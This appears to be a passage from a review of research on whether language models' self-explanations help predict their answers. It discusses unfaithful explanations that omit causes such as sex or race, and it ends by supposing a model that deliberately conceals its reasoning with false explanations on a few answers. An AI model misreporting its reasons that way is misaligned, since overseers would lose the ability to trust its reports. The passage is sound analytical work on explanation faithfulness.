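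The gain from explanations grew with size among the Qwen 3 models, but the small Gemma 3 4B had the highest gain of all. Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason made no clear difference to the gain, and giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 more time increased it only slightly. For the Qwen 3 models, the explanation addressed to the user was more useful than the preceding reasoning text, which was about five times as long. The longer text may have buried the relevant factors among irrelevant details.

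Explanations could not have made every prediction right, because the models sometimes give different answers when run twice on the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this variation limited the normalised gain to 78 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35 per cent for both, so most of the shortfall from 100 per cent had other causes.

Explanations helped partly by making predictors less likely to expect changes that did not occur. When a model's answer stayed the same, predictors wrongly expected it to change 17 to 39 per cent of the time without explanations and 12 to 20 per cent of the time with them. The two predictors that were most accurate without explanations gained only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. A more capable reader might therefore benefit less than the average predictor did.

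### Whether a model knows something about itself

An explanation might improve predictions just by listing sensible considerations that any model would take into account. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The second model had no access to the first one's internal workings. This table gives the normalised gains for the three best models in each family.

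| Model family | With its own explanations | With another family's explanations | Advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A case from the employee data shows how a model's own explanation can help people predict its answers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in an entry-level sales job would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation gave most weight to her short tenure of less than two years. Claude's emphasised that her pay and position were low for someone of her age and education. In the changed record, the employee had been there three to five years and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors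 were right when they had the model's own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage was statistically significant in every family, including Gemma 3, whose models do not generate reasoning text before they answer. The Gemma 3 result rules out the simplest explanation, that models summarise reasoning text which outsiders cannot see. But it does not prove that a model can observe its own computation. Claude may associate low pay with leaving, both when it predicts and when it explains, and its explanations would then tend to match its predictions without any self-observation.

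Explanations from models in another family provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit of the model's own explanations, although they could not have been reports of what happened inside it. Mayne and colleagues treat an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour, so an outsider's guess at the reasons would also count as largely faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg use a stricter definition, which requires an explanation to reflect the model's actual reasoning. Normalised gain is evidence that explanations are useful, but only weak evidence that they are faithful in this stricter sense.

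### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong when given it. This happened in 5.8 per cent of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1 per cent for Qwen 3 0.6B, with most of the larger models between 6 and 8 per cent. These figures probably overstate how often the explanations caused the errors, because some predictors might also have been wrong without them, and some answers may have been unstable.

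In their most striking example, a self-driving car with failed brakes can either continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. GPT-5.2's explanation was that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving into people, and Claude's was that the car should not take active measures to harm anyone.

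When the researchers swapped the sexes, both models chose to swerve and kill the four men. The stated principles apply equally to both versions, so anyone who relied on them would have predicted the wrong answer. Both models spared the women each time, which suggests that sex influenced the choice. But one pair of answers from each model cannot establish this, because either model might have answered differently on another run.

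In an income example, the explanation may have left out a relevant factor rather than stated a false principle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Its explanation gave her occupation as the main reason and mentioned the gap between men's and women's pay, but not race or marital status. When the record described a Black, divorced woman with the same job, the model predicted a lower income. Race and marital status changed together, so the example doesn't show which one made the difference.

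Mayne and colleagues also looked for features that made misleading explanations more common. In the income data, changes in education and occupation did so, while changes in race, sex and age made little difference. In the breast cancer data, misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when the two records differed in radiation therapy as when they did not. The researchers infer that models mostly struggle to describe complicated reasoning and are not hiding social bias. However, if changing race seldom alters a model's answer, an explanation that omits race will seldom cause a wrong prediction, though it could still omit race in the few cases where it matters.

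Explanations helped least with the moral dilemmas, where the average normalised gain was 6.0 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent for the diabetes data. For some models, they made predictions worse. Predictors made about 30 per cent more mistakes on Gemma 3 12B's moral choices, for example, when they had its explanations. Gains were also small in a separate test on social stereotypes, at 9.4 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 2.9 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. Self-explanations may therefore be least reliable on moral and social questions, where people most want to know a model's reasons.

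### What people learned from self-explanations

Hong and Roth tested people as well as language models. In their study, 28 university student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no general knowledge questions. For example, GPT-4 had answered "no" when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. Participants then had to predict its answer when asked whether they could if someone modified them to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.

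As in Hase and Bansal's test, participants went through two phases and saw the model's explanation of its original answer only in the second. For the Oscars, the explanation was that the statuettes differed from pins in shape and weight and would be damaged. Half of the explanations were chains of thought and half were justifications given after the answer. Each time, participants chose "yes" or "no", rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their choice.

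The researchers changed each of 50 questions in seven ways. These are the results, with 100 predictions behind each percentage except those in the last row:

| How the question changed | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 generated a follow-up question | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| GPT-4 generated a follow-up question | 46% | 47% | +1 |
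| Llama 3.3 generated a follow-up question | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| An "if" clause changed the circumstances | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| The question included extra background facts | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| A related word replaced a key term | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| A word such as "some" became stronger or weaker | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 |

The overall gain is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. No group went through both phases without explanations, so the gain could also come from seeing the questions a second time. Explanations did not help with two of the seven kinds of question. Hong and Roth's summary that explanations "consistently improve" predictions is therefore too strong a claim about the people in their study.

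Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, far more than their accuracy did. Those who had been moderately confident became confident or very confident, but they were still wrong more than a third of the time.

Participants' comments help explain the mixed results. Explanations were useful when they contained a criterion that also applied to the changed question. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to predict how the model would answer a question about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations were less useful when the new question changed a condition they did not cover. In one explanation, the answer depended on whether "all conditions align", and when the conditions changed, a participant could not tell whether the model would still answer that a dealer could buy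 a Boeing 737-800.

Some explanations led people away from predictions they had already got right. One participant noticed that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this comment to illustrate how a plausible detail can mislead someone when it does not determine the model's answer.

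### Why model predictors gained more

Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions, and the models' gains were much larger than the people's. Explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, by about 30 percentage points on average, and that of GPT-4.1 by about 15. But unlike the people, the models could answer that they were unable to guess, and Hong and Roth counted those answers as wrong.

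Counting refusals as wrong makes a large difference to the results. On one set of questions, the weaker model guessed 44.2 per cent of the time without explanations and 77.2 per cent of the time with them. Its accuracy over all the questions rose from 35.8 to 65.9 per cent, but its accuracy on the questions where it guessed rose only from 80.8 to 85.4 per cent. If a coin flip had replaced every refusal, accuracy would have been about 63.7 per cent without explanations and 77.3 per cent with them, a gain of about 14 points instead of 30.

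The kind of changed question for which explanations helped most also depended on who was predicting. People gained most when the new question contained extra background facts. For those questions, GPT-4's explanations raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by only one or two points, because it was already above 80 per cent without them, while the weaker model gained more than 20 points.

Language models are a doubtful substitute for people in these tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the participants' predictions about 60 per cent of the time, with or without explanations, and GPT-4.1 matched them about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

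This limits what Mayne and colleagues' results imply for human readers. Their five predictors were all more recent than Hong and Roth's weaker one and always made a prediction, so refusals cannot explain their gains. But a language model can compare every sentence of an explanation with a changed record, while a person may get tired or bored and skim.

The questions differed too. An explanation of an income prediction often covers the features that change in the next record, whereas a general knowledge question can require a fact that the explanation didn't include. Mayne and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues' example of a model explaining that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The changed question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, a reader has to know what weight the model will give for a dollar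 bill, which even a perfectly faithful explanation about the hummingbird would not reveal. Researchers would have to give people the records that Mayne and colleagues used in order to separate the effect of the readers from that of the questions.

### How an explanation can omit a cause and still help

Explanations often look unfaithful in hidden-cue tests and informative in simulation tests. Both results can be true because a hidden-cue test checks whether an explanation mentions one particular cause, while a simulation test averages over many changed questions, most of which may not involve that cause.

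Suppose a language model assesses loan applications and explains its decisions in terms of income and debt. It also uses race, which its explanations never mention. A reader of these explanations predicts the model's answers to 100 changed applications. In 90 of them, income or debt is different. In the other ten, only race is different, which changes the model's answer.

| Feature that changed | Applications | Right without explanations | Right with explanations |
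|---|---|---|---|
| Income or debt | 90 | 65 | 77 |
| Race | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 79 |

Accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, a normalised gain of 0.30, which is about as high as for the better models Mayne and colleagues tested. Yet the explanations make the reader worse at predicting decisions that depend on race, because they suggest that only income and debt matter.

Whether such explanations are good enough depends on their purpose. A bank that wants a rough idea of how the model treats ordinary applicants would benefit from them. A regulator who wants to know whether the model discriminates would be misled, even if the average gain is high. She would do better to change the race on a sample of applications, keep everything else the same, and run the model again.

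These simulation tests also don't address deliberate concealment. The models had no clear reason to misreport how they judged patients or employees, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for a model that did. Such a model could give false explanations for only the few answers whose basis it was concealing, which would hardly lower its average score.
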